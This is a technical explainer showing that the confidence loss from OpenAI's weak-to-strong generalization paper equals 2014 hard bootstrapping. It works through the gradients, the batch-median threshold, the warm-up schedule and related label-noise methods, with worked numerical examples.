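# The auxiliary confidence loss in weak-to-strong training as hard bootstrapping

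## What problem was the confidence loss meant to solve?

The auxiliary confidence loss is a training objective for a large language model that learns a task from the answers of a smaller, less accurate model. A training objective, or loss, measures how far a model's predictions are from their targets, and training reduces it. Plain training on the smaller model's answers can copy its mistakes along with its knowledge. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a December 2023 OpenAI paper by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, proposed the confidence loss to try to pass on the knowledge without the mistakes.

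The team was ultimately concerned with human supervisors. Developers steer chat assistants largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. If a model writes a million lines of intricate code, they mostly can't, and some of their ratings will be wrong. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) treat this as a current problem in *Trust Functions*, since language models already match or beat people on some complex tasks.

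### The weak-to-strong experiment

In 2023 nobody had a broadly superhuman model to test, so Burns and colleagues moved the whole problem down the scale and put a small model in the human's place. The experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels. (Pretraining is the long first stage, on a mass of general text; fine-tuning is a short second stage on one task.) The result is the *weak supervisor*.
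2. Run the weak supervisor on fresh examples and record its predictions. These are the *weak labels*, and some of them are wrong.
3. Fine-tune a much larger pretrained model on the weak labels alone. This is the *strong student*.

For comparison, the team fine-tuned the same large model on true labels. That model, the *strong ceiling*, shows roughly what the student could do with error-free labels. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute varied by a factor of about ten million.

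The yardstick is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the ceiling gets 90%, and the student gets 75%. The student has closed 15 points of the 30-point gap, so PGR is 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, one that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor scores below 0. PGR divides by the gap, so small measurement errors change it a lot when the gap is small. With a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling at 62%, a one-point error in the student's accuracy moves PGR by 0.5. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment on openly available models, left four datasets out of its comparisons because the supervisor, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect on them.

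Researchers still use both the set-up and the metric. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a dataset of chat preferences. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as research agents, then reached 0.97 in five more days. A high PGR can overstate how well a method works, though. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the agents' better ideas on a production-scale model and gained half a point, which was within the noise.

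Burns and colleagues named two ways in which using a small model in place of a human supervisor may make the problem too easy. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, having trained on so much human text, whereas a large model has had no special training in predicting a small one. Models may therefore be more likely to copy their supervisor in the real case than in the experiment. Second, the pretraining text already contained examples of people doing many of the test tasks competently. There would be no such examples for skills beyond the human level, so those skills might be harder to elicit with weak labels.

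### What plain training rewards

Take a task with two possible answers, class 0 and class 1. A *hard label* is just one of the two numbers. A *soft label* is a probability: the supervisor might put 0.7 on class 1. Write w for that weak label and p for the probability that the student puts on class 1. The usual loss for such tasks is *cross-entropy*:

CE(p, w) = −w log p − (1 − w) log(1 − p)

With a hard label of 1 the second term vanishes and the loss is −log p. That is 0.11 if the student puts 0.9 on the right class and 2.30 if it puts only 0.1 there, so confident errors cost a lot. With a soft label, the loss is lowest when p equals w exactly. (Setting the derivative to zero gives w/p = (1 − w)/(1 − p), which only p = w satisfies.)

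The supervisor can also be wrong, for example by giving a weak label of 0.7 when the true class is 0. A student that copies the supervisor and outputs 0.7 has a loss of 0.61, while a student that correctly outputs 0.1 has a loss of 1.64, so training pushes the correct student towards the wrong answer. *Naive fine-tuning*, which uses only cross-entropy to the weak labels, does this on every example that the supervisor got wrong.

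### Errors that a student can learn

Machine learning researchers had studied wrong labels for years under the name *label noise*, and the type of noise matters. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard taxonomy. *Symmetric noise* flips a label to any other class with equal probability. *Asymmetric noise* favours some confusions over others, so that "dog" becomes "cat" more often than it becomes "fish". In both, the chance of an error depends at most on the true class, so any two pictures of dogs are equally likely to be mislabelled. With *instance-dependent noise*, the chance depends on the particular input, so a blurry picture of a dog can be more likely to be mislabelled than a sharp one.

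Random errors do little harm if there are enough examples. If 40% of the labels in a balanced two-class task are flipped at random, the best possible fit to those labels gives class 1 a probability of 0.6 where the true label is 1 and 0.4 where it is 0. Rounding to the nearer class then gives the right answer every time. But if a supervisor reads every sentence with a double negative backwards, its errors follow a rule, and a student that fits the labels well enough will learn that rule and apply it to new sentences.

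Real errors, like the double negative, tend to depend on the input. *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (Chen, Ye et al., 2020) tested this on a million clothing images with many wrong labels. The team estimated that if the errors didn't depend on the individual image, a classifier would disagree with at least about 38% of the noisy labels on unseen images. Their network disagreed with only 16%, so it had learned to predict some of the errors on images it had never trained on. The team then created artificial noise by flipping the labels of the images for which a network leaned most towards a wrong class. A weak supervisor makes similar errors by accident. Networks fitted this noise more easily than random flips at the same rate, and their best test accuracy was lower.

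Human errors behave in much the same way. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to label a well-known set of small photographs, with three workers labeling each picture. They then built a hard version of the dataset by using a wrong label for every picture that had received one, which made about 40% of the labels wrong. A network trained on these labels with plain cross-entropy scored 9 points lower than one trained on artificial errors that confused the same classes at the same rates. On a related set with 100 classes, the gap was only 1.2 points.

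Burns and colleagues built supervisors that used only part of the student's internal features, so the student could reproduce their labels exactly. The student barely improved on these labels, but when they were replaced with randomly corrupted ones of the same accuracy, it was much more accurate than its labels. In a more extreme test, they wrote the supervisor's answer into every prompt, which made copying trivial. The average PGR of naive fine-tuning fell to 0.002, from about 0.2 on the unaltered tasks.

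*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) analyses a simple student that can represent only certain patterns and fits its labels by least squares. The student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In the paper's example, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 after learning from one group and 6 after learning from the other. Fine-tuning a language model is much messier, but the accuracy of the labels clearly doesn't determine how well the student will do.

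### Why the student has to disagree

Naive fine-tuning trains the student to reproduce its supervisor's labels. A student that did this perfectly on the test set would have the supervisor's accuracy, and so a PGR of 0. EleutherAI concluded that the method works only if the student is not too good at minimising its loss.

A given PGR requires a minimum amount of disagreement between student and supervisor. With two classes, one of them is right whenever they differ, so the student gains a point over the supervisor for each error it overturns and loses one for each correct answer it overturns. In the example above, going from 60% to 75% takes disagreement on at least 15% of the test questions, and reaching the ceiling takes at least 30%. But disagreement helps only where the supervisor is wrong, and the weak labels are the student's only direct evidence of what the task is. Reed, Lee and colleagues,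 who had earlier let image classifiers overrule their labels, warned in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping* (2014) that too much scepticism could produce a "delusional agent".

Naive students beat their supervisors in most of the experiments by Burns and colleagues. Training is short and the data are finite, so the students never fully learn to copy their supervisors, but they still copy too much. On the language tasks, stopping each run when its true accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by 15 percentage points compared with the end of training. Choosing that point requires the true labels, so this isn't a legitimate method, but it means that many students were more accurate partway through training than at the end.

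The student might outperform its supervisor because of what it learned in pretraining. A model that can write complicated code presumably has some internal representation of whether code does what the user asked. The supervisor then only has to indicate which of the distinctions the model can already make is the relevant one. In EleutherAI's Bayesian version of this argument, the labels are better evidence for the supervisor's flawed rules than for the truth, but the pretrained student starts with a higher prior on the truth. Burns and colleagues want the student to learn "the intent of the supervisor" and not its mistakes. Their loss is meant to encourage this by rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, including those that contradict the weak labels.

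More familiar remedies had worked poorly in preliminary, lightly tuned trials. Neither stronger regularisation (which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely) nor an existing loss designed to tolerate label noise improved results significantly. Training only on the supervisor's most confident labels helped when the labels were around 60% accurate, but stopped helping when accuracy reached around 70% to 80%.

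### The three families of tasks

Burns and colleagues tested their methods on tasks in three formats.

The first family is 22 public language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, which the team turned into yes-or-no questions. Each multiple-choice question became several question-and-answer pairs, labeled 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong, with equal numbers of each. The team also discarded examples at random wherever one class made up more than 55% of a dataset, so guessing scores 50%. The weak labels are soft, meaning they are probabilities rather than 0s and 1s.

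The second task is chess puzzles. The input is the list of moves that led to a position, and the model has to write the best next move as text, for instance "Qxc1+". The weak label is the move to which the supervisor assigns the highest probability, without the probability itself.

The third comes from the reward models behind ChatGPT. A reward model predicts which of two replies a person would prefer, and RLHF uses its scores to train the assistant. Each example contains a conversation, two candidate replies and the human labeller's choice between them. The model scores each reply, and the difference between the scores, mapped to the range from 0 to 1, is its probability that the second reply is better, so these weak labels are soft too.

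### Two methods called "bootstrapping"

The word "bootstrapping" has two meanings in this literature, and the 2023 paper uses both. The confidence loss follows the meaning used by Reed and colleagues, who handle label noise within a single model by training it on a mix of the given label and its own current prediction. They had in mind the phrase "pulling oneself up by one's own bootstraps" and David Yarowsky's 1995 method, which grew a word-sense classifier from a few labelled sentences by training it on its own output.

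In their chess experiments, Burns and colleagues use "bootstrapping" to mean training a chain of models. A small model labels data for a slightly larger one, that one labels data for the next, and so on up to the largest. None of the models uses its own predictions as targets. This report calls this method *bootstrapping through intermediate models*. The 2014 methods include the model's own prediction in the target, using its single most likely class in *hard bootstrapping* and its full set of probabilities in *soft bootstrapping*.

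## Is the confidence loss the same as hard bootstrapping?

The confidence loss is the same as hard bootstrapping as long as the threshold stays at 0.5. It then matches, term by term, the loss that Reed and colleagues published in 2014 for detecting objects in photographs. In 2023, Burns and colleagues changed the settings and applied the loss to a very different kind of model and a very different kind of wrong label.

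### Relabelling during training

A wrong label often clashes with the labels of similar inputs. Suppose fifty of a thousand images of the digit 7 are labeled 1. A network that has learned a little about digits will represent those fifty much like the other sevens, so it will tend to predict 7 for them too. Reed and colleagues treat this as a reason to doubt the label. They call a prediction *consistent* if the network makes the same prediction for similar inputs, meaning inputs that are close together in the network's internal features.

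Because bootstrapping mixes the network's current prediction into the target, a label that contradicts the prediction pulls less hard than it would in plain training. If the predictions are more accurate than the labels, the mixture improves on the labels. Training on it then improves the network, which improves the next targets. (If the predictions are worse, the same loop entrenches the mistakes.)

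Write yₖ for the given label, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class, and qₖ for the probability that the network gives to class k. The number β is the share of the target that comes from the given label. The soft and hard losses are:

L_soft = −Σₖ [βyₖ + (1 − β)qₖ] log qₖ

L_hard = −Σₖ [βyₖ + (1 − β)zₖ] log qₖ

In the hard version, zₖ is 1 for the network's most likely class and 0 for the rest. Say the label is "cat", β is 0.8, and the network gives 0.6 to "dog", 0.3 to "cat" and 0.1 to "fox". The soft target is then 0.86 cat, 0.12 dog and 0.02 fox. The hard target is 0.8 cat, 0.2 dog and 0 fox.

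(The 2014 paper prints both formulas without the minus sign. Taken literally, minimising them would push the probability of the labelled class towards zero. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, print the hard version with the sign in place.)

Soft and hard bootstrapping are the two ends of a scale. A network produces a raw score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities. Multiplying all the scores by a constant greater than 1 before the conversion makes the probabilities more extreme. With two classes and a prediction of 0.6, a multiplier of 5 gives 0.88, a multiplier of 20 gives 0.9997, and the limit is 1. A multiplier of 1 gives soft bootstrapping and an infinite one gives hard bootstrapping. Reed and colleagues tested only those two settings. They call the multiplier a temperature, but most papers divide by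 the temperature, so their infinite temperature is a temperature of zero in those papers.

Reed and colleagues also compare bootstrapping to expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard way to fit a model when part of the data is hidden. EM alternates between estimating the hidden part with the current model and refitting the model to those estimates. In bootstrapping, the true labels are hidden, the mixed target serves as the estimate, and a training step on that target serves as the refit. The procedure is only "EM-like" because a real EM algorithm would derive its estimates from an explicit model of how true labels turn into wrong ones. Reed and colleagues built such a model as an alternative, with a learned table of which classes get confused and an extra term for reconstructing the input. Bootstrapping needs neither, so it is much easier to add to an existing network.

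### How well it worked on images

The cleanest of the 2014 experiments used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Reed and colleagues drew one random permutation of the ten labels and applied it to a varying share of the training examples, so a mislabelled 3 always became the same wrong digit. The best β was 0.8 for hard bootstrapping and 0.95 for soft, so the network's own prediction made up 20% and 5% of the target, respectively. Hard bootstrapping did almost as well as the alternative that models the noise explicitly. Soft bootstrapping helped somewhat when many labels were wrong, but overall it was only slightly better than plain training.

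The other experiments used real labels. In the Toronto Faces Database, 4,178 of about 112,000 images are labeled with one of seven emotions, and people don't always agree on which emotion a face shows. The team also trained a detector to find people in photographs, where the main problem was missing labels. The detector estimates the probability that a person is present at each of many candidate locations. Annotators had overlooked some of the people, so many correct detections had a label of 0. If a photograph shows two people and only one has a label, plain training rewards the network for learning to tell them apart, when it should detect both.

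| Training | Emotion recognition (accuracy) | Person detection (average precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 85.3% | 30.9% |
| Soft bootstrapping | 85.6% | 43.6% |
| Hard bootstrapping | 86.8% | 44.6% |

Hard bootstrapping did better than soft on both tasks. Much of the large gain in person detection was possible with a simpler, earlier method, which leaves the four most confident detections out of the loss and reached 44.1%. On a broader task with 200 kinds of object, bootstrapping the part of the system that proposes locations raised mean average precision only from 39.8% to 40.3%.

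Arazo and colleagues later found that bootstrapping with the 2014 settings barely changed accuracy. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and replaced 80% of the labels with random ones. Final accuracy was 25.3% with plain training, 24.8% with soft bootstrapping and 25.7% with hard bootstrapping. They attribute this to the small, fixed weight on the network's prediction, since 20% of the target is too little to correct a wrong label.

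So Arazo and colleagues let the weight vary from one example to the next. Networks take longer to learn random labels than correct ones, so a high loss early in training suggests that a label is wrong. They turned each example's loss into a probability that its label was wrong, and used that as the weight. With weights set this way, hard bootstrapping finished at 64.2% and soft bootstrapping at 27.8%. This is much better evidence for hardening than anything in the 2014 paper, although it comes from random errors, which a weak supervisor doesn't make.

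### The two losses are one formula

The 2023 loss has two terms. As before, p is the probability that the student puts on class 1, w is the weak label, and CE is cross-entropy. The hardened prediction z is 1 if p is above the threshold t, and 0 otherwise. The mixing weight α sets the balance:

L = (1 − α) CE(p, w) + α CE(p, z)

The first term rewards agreement with the supervisor. The second rewards the student for moving further towards the answer it already favours.

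For a fixed p, cross-entropy is a straight-line function of its target. Averaging two cross-entropies therefore gives the same result as taking one cross-entropy to the averaged target. Written out:

(1 − α) CE(p, w) + α CE(p, z) = −[(1 − α)w + αz] log p − [(1 − α)(1 − w) + α(1 − z)] log(1 − p)

= CE(p, T), where T = (1 − α)w + αz

The last step works because the two brackets add up to 1, so the second one is 1 − T.

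Now take the loss that Reed and colleagues used for person detection. For a single location, and in the same letters, it is:

−[βw + (1 − β)z] log p − [β(1 − w) + (1 − β)(1 − z)] log(1 − p), with z = 1 if p > 0.5

Set β = 1 − α. The first bracket becomes (1 − α)w + αz, which is T, and the second becomes (1 − α)(1 − w) + α(1 − z), which is 1 − T. Nothing is left over. The 2023 loss with t = 0.5 is the 2014 detection loss, applied to one yes-or-no question instead of a sum over locations. (Anyone comparing the two papers should watch the letters. The 2014 paper uses t for the given label, while the 2023 paper uses it for the threshold.)

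Burns and colleagues give the one-target form in their appendix, call it a "self-bootstrapping loss" and cite Reed and colleagues. EleutherAI also writes out both forms. In the code that Burns and colleagues released, the confidence loss function builds the mixed target and then takes a single cross-entropy to it, so it never computes the "auxiliary" term separately.

### What hardening does to the gradient

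Training adjusts a model in small steps based on the gradient of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the model's outputs change. The self-term's effect is easiest to see in the gradient on the student's *logit*, s = log(p / (1 − p)), which is the raw score behind its prediction. A logit of 0 means p = 0.5, and larger logits mean larger probabilities.

The derivative of CE(p, T) with respect to p, with T fixed, is (p − T) / (p(1 − p)). The derivative of p with respect to s is p(1 − p). Multiplying them leaves

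gradient on s = p − T = (1 − α)(p − w) + α(p − z)

A negative gradient raises p and a positive one lowers it, so training moves p towards T. The part with w comes from the weak label, and the part with z comes from the student. There are three plausible ways to build the student's part, and they behave very differently.

The self-term's gradient is p − z, where z is the hardened prediction. Because z changes only when p crosses the threshold, it adds no extra derivative term elsewhere. At p = 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5, z is 1, so the gradient is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4.

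If the target uses the student's soft prediction and is held constant, as in the EM reading, the confidence term's gradient is p − p, which is zero for every p. The remaining gradient is (1 − α)(p − w), so the student trains as it would under naive fine-tuning but with smaller steps. Adam, the default optimiser in the released code, mostly removes that difference because it divides out the overall scale of the gradient.

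If the target is the soft prediction p and the gradient flows through the target, the training step also accounts for how changing p changes the target. The self-term is then −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is the *entropy* of the prediction, a measure of how undecided it is. Its gradient with respect to the logit s is −s·p(1 − p). At p = 0.6, s is about 0.405, so the gradient is −0.405 × 0.24, or about −0.10.

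The table gives the gradient of the self-term alone, before multiplying by α, for predictions above a threshold of 0.5:

| Student's prediction p | Hardened | Soft, target constant | Soft, gradient through target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | −0.49 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 0.60 | −0.40 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 0.80 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.22 |
| 0.90 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 0 | −0.05 |

At p = 0.6 the hardened version pushes about four times as hard as the entropy version, but it isn't simply stronger. Above about 0.78, the entropy version is the stronger of the two. Hardening puts most of its force on predictions that the student has barely decided, while an entropy penalty mostly sharpens predictions that are already fairly confident and does nothing at all at exactly 0.5. (In the released code, the student's output layer starts at zero, so every prediction starts at exactly 0.5.)

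The 2014 paper describes soft bootstrapping both as EM-like and as equivalent to an entropy penalty, but these descriptions imply different gradients. The reported 12.7-point gain in person detection would be hard to get from smaller steps alone, so Reed and colleagues probably let the gradient flow through the target. In hard bootstrapping, it makes no difference whether the gradient flows through the target.

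### Where the student comes to rest

The gradient also determines whether a student can keep a correct answer that its supervisor contradicts. In the earlier example, the weak label is 0.7, the true class is 0, and the student correctly outputs 0.1. We consider that example in isolation, give both halves of the loss equal weight (α = 0.5), and assume training runs until the prediction stops moving.

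With a soft self-term and a constant target, the prediction climbs to 0.7, just as it does under naive fine-tuning.

With hardening and a threshold of 0.5, z is 0 and the target is 0.35. The prediction rises from 0.1 to 0.35 and stops there. The student becomes less confident but still predicts class 0.

An entropy penalty gives a worse outcome than naive fine-tuning. At p = 0.1, the penalty pushes down with a force of 0.20 and the weak label pushes up with a force of 0.60, so the prediction rises. Once the prediction passes 0.5, the penalty also pushes it up. It settles at about 0.90, leaving the student more confident in the wrong answer than its supervisor was. At equal weights, this happens with any weak label above 0.5, no matter how confident the student was in class 0 at the start. A heavier penalty can prevent this. With α = 0.75 and the same label of 0.7, a student that starts below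 about 0.40 still predicts class 0 after training.

So hardening matters because it lets the student settle on the side of the threshold where it started, whether its answer is right or wrong. In the same example, a student that starts at 0.6 has a hardened prediction of 1 and a target of 0.85, so it ends at 0.85 and is wrong with more confidence than the supervisor. The loss is lower at that resting point (0.42) than at the correct one (0.65), so training would end at the wrong one if it could jump freely between them. A student that starts with the correct answer keeps it only because training moves in small steps.

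In a real network, examples share weights, so a prediction can cross the threshold because of what the student learned from other examples. This can correct the student's initial errors or spread them. The formula alone doesn't determine which will happen. It depends on whether the student's predictions are mostly right when the self-term takes effect.

Hardening also has a drawback. When a prediction moves from 0.49 to 0.51, the gradient of the self-term jumps from +0.49 to −0.49. Arazo and colleagues found that hard bootstrapping made the loss swing widely when most labels were wrong, so they tried starting with soft targets and gradually hardening them. With 90% of the CIFAR-10 labels randomised, this raised final accuracy from 50.0% to 68.7% in a version of their method that also blends pairs of images. At lower noise levels, gradual hardening generally did slightly worse.

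Burns and colleagues also tried a soft target proportional to the product of the supervisor's and the student's probabilities, and held it constant. Unlike the soft mixture, this target doesn't cancel. For a weak label of 0.7 and a student at 0.1, the target is about 0.21, so the label's pull falls from 0.6 to about 0.11. But the target always lies on the label's side of the student's prediction, so on a single example the pull is weaker but never reverses. In preliminary runs on two language tasks, this loss beat naive fine-tuning but did much worse than the hardened one.

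### Entropy minimisation and pseudo-labels

The main text of the 2023 paper introduces the confidence loss as closely related to entropy minimisation, and only the appendix gives the bootstrapping form. Judging by the gradients, the appendix describes the loss more exactly. The loss is still related to entropy minimisation, though, and the related methods help show what the self-term assumes.

Entropy minimisation comes from *semi-supervised learning*, in which only some of the training examples have labels. *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (Grandvalet and Bengio, 2004) introduced the method, which penalises undecided predictions on the unlabelled examples. In its two-class form, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy on the labelled examples plus λ times the entropy of the predictions on the unlabelled ones. The reasoning is that unlabelled examples are informative mainly when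 the classes overlap little. If the examples fall into two well-separated groups, a good boundary runs through the gap between them, so few examples lie near the boundary and few predictions are undecided.

The assumption can fail, and Grandvalet and Bengio tested a case where it does. In their main simulations, each class was its own cloud of points, and the penalty lowered the average error from 14.9% to 14.1%, compared with 10.4% when every label was known. They then drew the true boundary through the middle of both clouds, so that the gap between the clouds was irrelevant to the task. The penalty did no harm there, because they chose λ by checking predictions against labelled examples and ended up with a value close to zero. This safeguard relies on correct labels. A developer who ran the same check with only weak labels would end up choosing the λ that made the student agree most with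 its supervisor.

Pseudo-labelling is closer to the confidence loss. *Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) describes training on the network's most likely class for each unlabelled example as though it were the true label, and recomputing that class at every update. With two classes, the loss on these labels is the term CE(p, z). On handwritten digits, pseudo-labelling reduced the test error from 8.57% to 5.03% when 600 training images were labelled and the rest were unlabelled, and from 21.89% to 16.15% when 100 were labelled.

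Lee describes pseudo-labelling as equivalent to entropy minimisation. The two do have the same goal, since both losses are smallest when every prediction is 0 or 1. Lee also measured the entropy of the predictions on unlabelled digits and found that it fell from 0.035 to 0.007. But the table of gradients shows that they get there by different routes. An undecided prediction gets a strong push from a pseudo-label and hardly any from an entropy penalty. Burns and colleagues tried the entropy penalty as well, and in fine-tuning it generally did less well than the hardened version. (Their appendix prints that penalty without its minus sign. Minimising the formula as printed would push every prediction towards 0.5.)

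The confidence loss also differs from Lee's pseudo-labelling in which examples get the self-term. Lee uses pseudo-labels only for examples that have no other label. In weak-to-strong training, every example has a weak label, and the strong model's hardened prediction can override it. Hard bootstrapping also applies the self-term to examples that already have labels, which is another reason to treat it as the direct ancestor.

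### What changed between 2014 and 2023

Reed and colleagues mixed the network's predictions with given labels of 0 or 1, while the weak labels on the language tasks are probabilities. The algebra is the same for both, because cross-entropy accepts any target between 0 and 1. But when a weak label disagrees with the hardened prediction, a less confident label moves the target less. With α = 0.5 and a hardened prediction of 0, a weak label of 0.95 gives a target of 0.475, while one of 0.55 gives 0.275.

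The only change to the formula itself is the threshold for hardening the student's predictions. In the 2014 version of hard bootstrapping, it was fixed at 0.5. Burns and colleagues reset it for every batch of training examples so that exactly half of the student's predictions count as class 1. As a result, the student's hardened prediction isn't always its most likely class.

The confidence loss gives the student's own prediction a weight that rises from zero over the first 20% of training to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, much larger than the 0.2 that hard bootstrapping used on MNIST. Lee had already increased the weight on pseudo-labels gradually, citing Grandvalet and Bengio's suggestion that a slow increase in λ would help training avoid poor solutions, and Reed and colleagues had named a time-dependent β as a direction for future work. Arazo and colleagues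 had already shown that a weight of 0.2 does little against heavy noise. For example, if a network confidently predicts class 0 and the label is wrongly 1, the hard bootstrapping target still gives class 1 a probability of 0.8.

The student in weak-to-strong training knows more at the start than the network in hard bootstrapping did. On MNIST and the Toronto faces, Reed and colleagues also began from a trained network, and they found that on MNIST this let them use a larger β and reach a good result faster. But that network had learned from the same noisy labels that the method was supposed to correct, so it could disagree with a label only where plain training had failed to fit that label. A large language model acquires knowledge in pretraining, before it sees any weak label. Its early disagreements with the supervisor are therefore more likely to contain new information, which makes a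 much larger α more reasonable than it was in 2014.

A weak supervisor's errors are harder to deal with because they depend on the input, whereas the errors on MNIST depended only on the digit and those on CIFAR-10 were random. Arazo and colleagues came closest to this case when they trained on a million clothing photographs with real labelling mistakes, mostly between similar-looking garments. Starting from a pretrained network, their method reached just over 71% accuracy, compared with just over 69% for plain training and 72.2% for the best earlier method. They found that a pretrained network easily fitted the wrong labels within a single pass through the data, which made them hard for their method to detect. They suspected that the structure of the errors and the small learning rate caused this. Weak-to-strong training also fine-tunes a pretrained model on structured errors, so success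 on random noise is a poor guide to how well the same formula will work there.

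## What do the adaptive threshold and the warm-up do?

The adaptive threshold keeps the student from giving every example the same answer, and the warm-up keeps it from relying on its own predictions before it has learned the task. Both matter more than they would have in the 2014 version of hard bootstrapping, because Burns and colleagues gave the student's own predictions much more weight, so a bad hardened prediction can do more damage.

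### Half of every batch

A batch is the group of examples that a model processes between two weight updates. For the language tasks, each batch has 32 examples. Burns and colleagues set the threshold t so that exactly 16 of the student's 32 predictions lie above it. Those 16 get z = 1 and the rest get z = 0. Any value between the two middle predictions works, so t is in effect the batch median. The hardened prediction therefore depends on an example's rank in its batch. A prediction of 0.6 becomes 1 if most of the others are lower and 0 if most are higher.

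With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the student can collapse into a single class. Suppose all of its predictions are above 0.5. Every z is then 1, and the self-term is −log p on every example. The easiest way to reduce it is to raise all the predictions together, regardless of the inputs. Every z stays at 1 as the predictions rise, so the self-term never pushes them back down. The weak labels can lower the targets, but not below 0.5 once α reaches 0.5. The student ends up predicting 1 for every example and scores 50% on a balanced test.

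Such a lopsided start is quite possible. Burns and colleagues replace the model's output layer with a *classification head*, which has one output per class. They copy into it the weights that the pretrained model uses to produce the characters "0" and "1". The student's first predictions therefore reflect how probable "1" is relative to "0" as the next piece of text, and the same character could be more probable on every input.

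The median prevents the collapse because raising all the predictions together doesn't change their ranking. Half of them still get z = 0. The gradient on each logit is p − T, so a shift common to the whole batch stops when the average of p − T is zero:

mean p = (1 − α) × mean w + α × mean z

With a fixed threshold, the mean of z is the share of the batch that the student currently puts in class 1, which can grow to 1. With the median as the threshold, the mean is always 1/2. If the weak labels also average 1/2, the loss pulls the average prediction back to 1/2 for any α.

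### A batch of four

A small batch shows what the rule does to individual examples. Here, "fixed" means a threshold of 0.5.

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's prediction p | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Weak label w | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| z, median | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Target, α = 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Target, α = 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
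| Target, α = 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.825 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| z, fixed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Target, fixed, α = 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The fixed threshold puts all four targets above one half, including the one for example 4, where the supervisor is fairly sure of class 0. The student's predictions average 0.69, and these targets would raise the average to 0.74. The median rule would lower it to 0.49.

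In example 2, the student and the supervisor disagree. Raising α from 0.2 to 0.5 moves the target from 0.44, on the supervisor's side of one half, to 0.65, on the student's side.

In example 3, the student and the supervisor both put 0.6 on class 1, but the rule sets z to 0 because two other predictions in the batch are higher. The target falls to 0.48, 0.3 or 0.15, depending on α, so training pushes the student away from the answer that both models favour. This may still be right if the student is biased towards class 1 on every example, because a prediction of 0.6 is then below its average and is weak evidence for class 0. But if three of the four examples belong to class 1, the rule mislabels at least one of them.

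### What the quota costs

Requiring half of the batch to be class 1 builds in a *prior*, an assumption about the answers that doesn't depend on the inputs. The prior is right on average for these datasets, because the team had balanced the classes, but it is usually wrong for a particular batch. If examples enter batches at random, about 14% of batches of 32 contain exactly 16 examples of each class. In a batch with 19 examples of class 1, three of them get z = 0 even if the student ranks every example perfectly. On average, a perfect student would have 2.2 of its 32 hardened predictions wrong, or 7%.

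These errors are probably fairly harmless. A confident student gives nearly the same prediction to all 19 examples of class 1, so tiny differences determine which three get the wrong label, and the choice will differ in other batches. The errors are closer to random label noise than to a rule the student could learn.

The quota also gives the student the true class balance, which the developers know because they had the true labels. A student trained with plain cross-entropy on the weak labels doesn't get this, although a developer could supply it afterwards by splitting the student's test predictions at their median. For unbalanced data, Burns and colleagues recommend taking the class share from the weak model's predictions, but a supervisor that predicts "yes" too often would then pass on that bias. If its labels average 0.7 on a balanced task, at least a fifth of the hardened predictions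 will be false "yes" predictions, however well the student ranks the examples.

Burns and colleagues found that balancing had a small or neutral effect for most datasets and pairs of models, and helped significantly in a few settings. They don't name those settings or give figures. This makes sense if collapse happens only occasionally. On a balanced task where the student doesn't favor either class, the median is already close to 0.5, so almost every example gets the same z under the adaptive threshold as under the fixed one.

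The metric also affects whether the benefit is visible. EleutherAI scored its models by ROC AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen class-1 example gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen class-0 example, which depends only on how the examples are ranked. A student that predicts class 1 for every example but still ranks them well loses accuracy but not AUC, so EleutherAI's comparison can't show the most direct benefit of balancing.

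Burns and colleagues consider the rule practical only when there are few classes. With ten equally common classes, the rule would assign 3.2 of the 32 examples to each, and with a hundred, most classes would get none in a given batch. A single ranking is also not enough for more than two classes, because an example can be a strong candidate for several classes.

### Other ways to encourage confidence

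Burns and colleagues also tried adding −(p − 0.5)² to the loss, which, like the entropy penalty, pushes predictions away from 0.5 without hardening them. Its gradient on the logit is −2(p − 0.5) × p(1 − p), or about −0.05 at p = 0.6, where the hardened self-term gives −0.4. Both penalties helped in preliminary *linear probing* experiments, in which the model stays frozen and only a new output layer is trained. In fine-tuning, the squared penalty, like the entropy penalty, generally did worse than the confidence loss.

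The paper also reports negative results with confidence losses when the classes were very unbalanced or when "the rebalancing procedure" was left out. (The section it cites doesn't describe such a procedure. The phrase probably means the adaptive threshold, but it could mean the balancing of the datasets.) The two penalties have the same weakness as a fixed threshold, since they reward confidence regardless of how many predictions fall on each side. If 90% of the examples belong to class 0, a student can start by predicting about 0.1 for all of them, and a confidence penalty then pushes the rare class-1 examples towards 0 with the rest.

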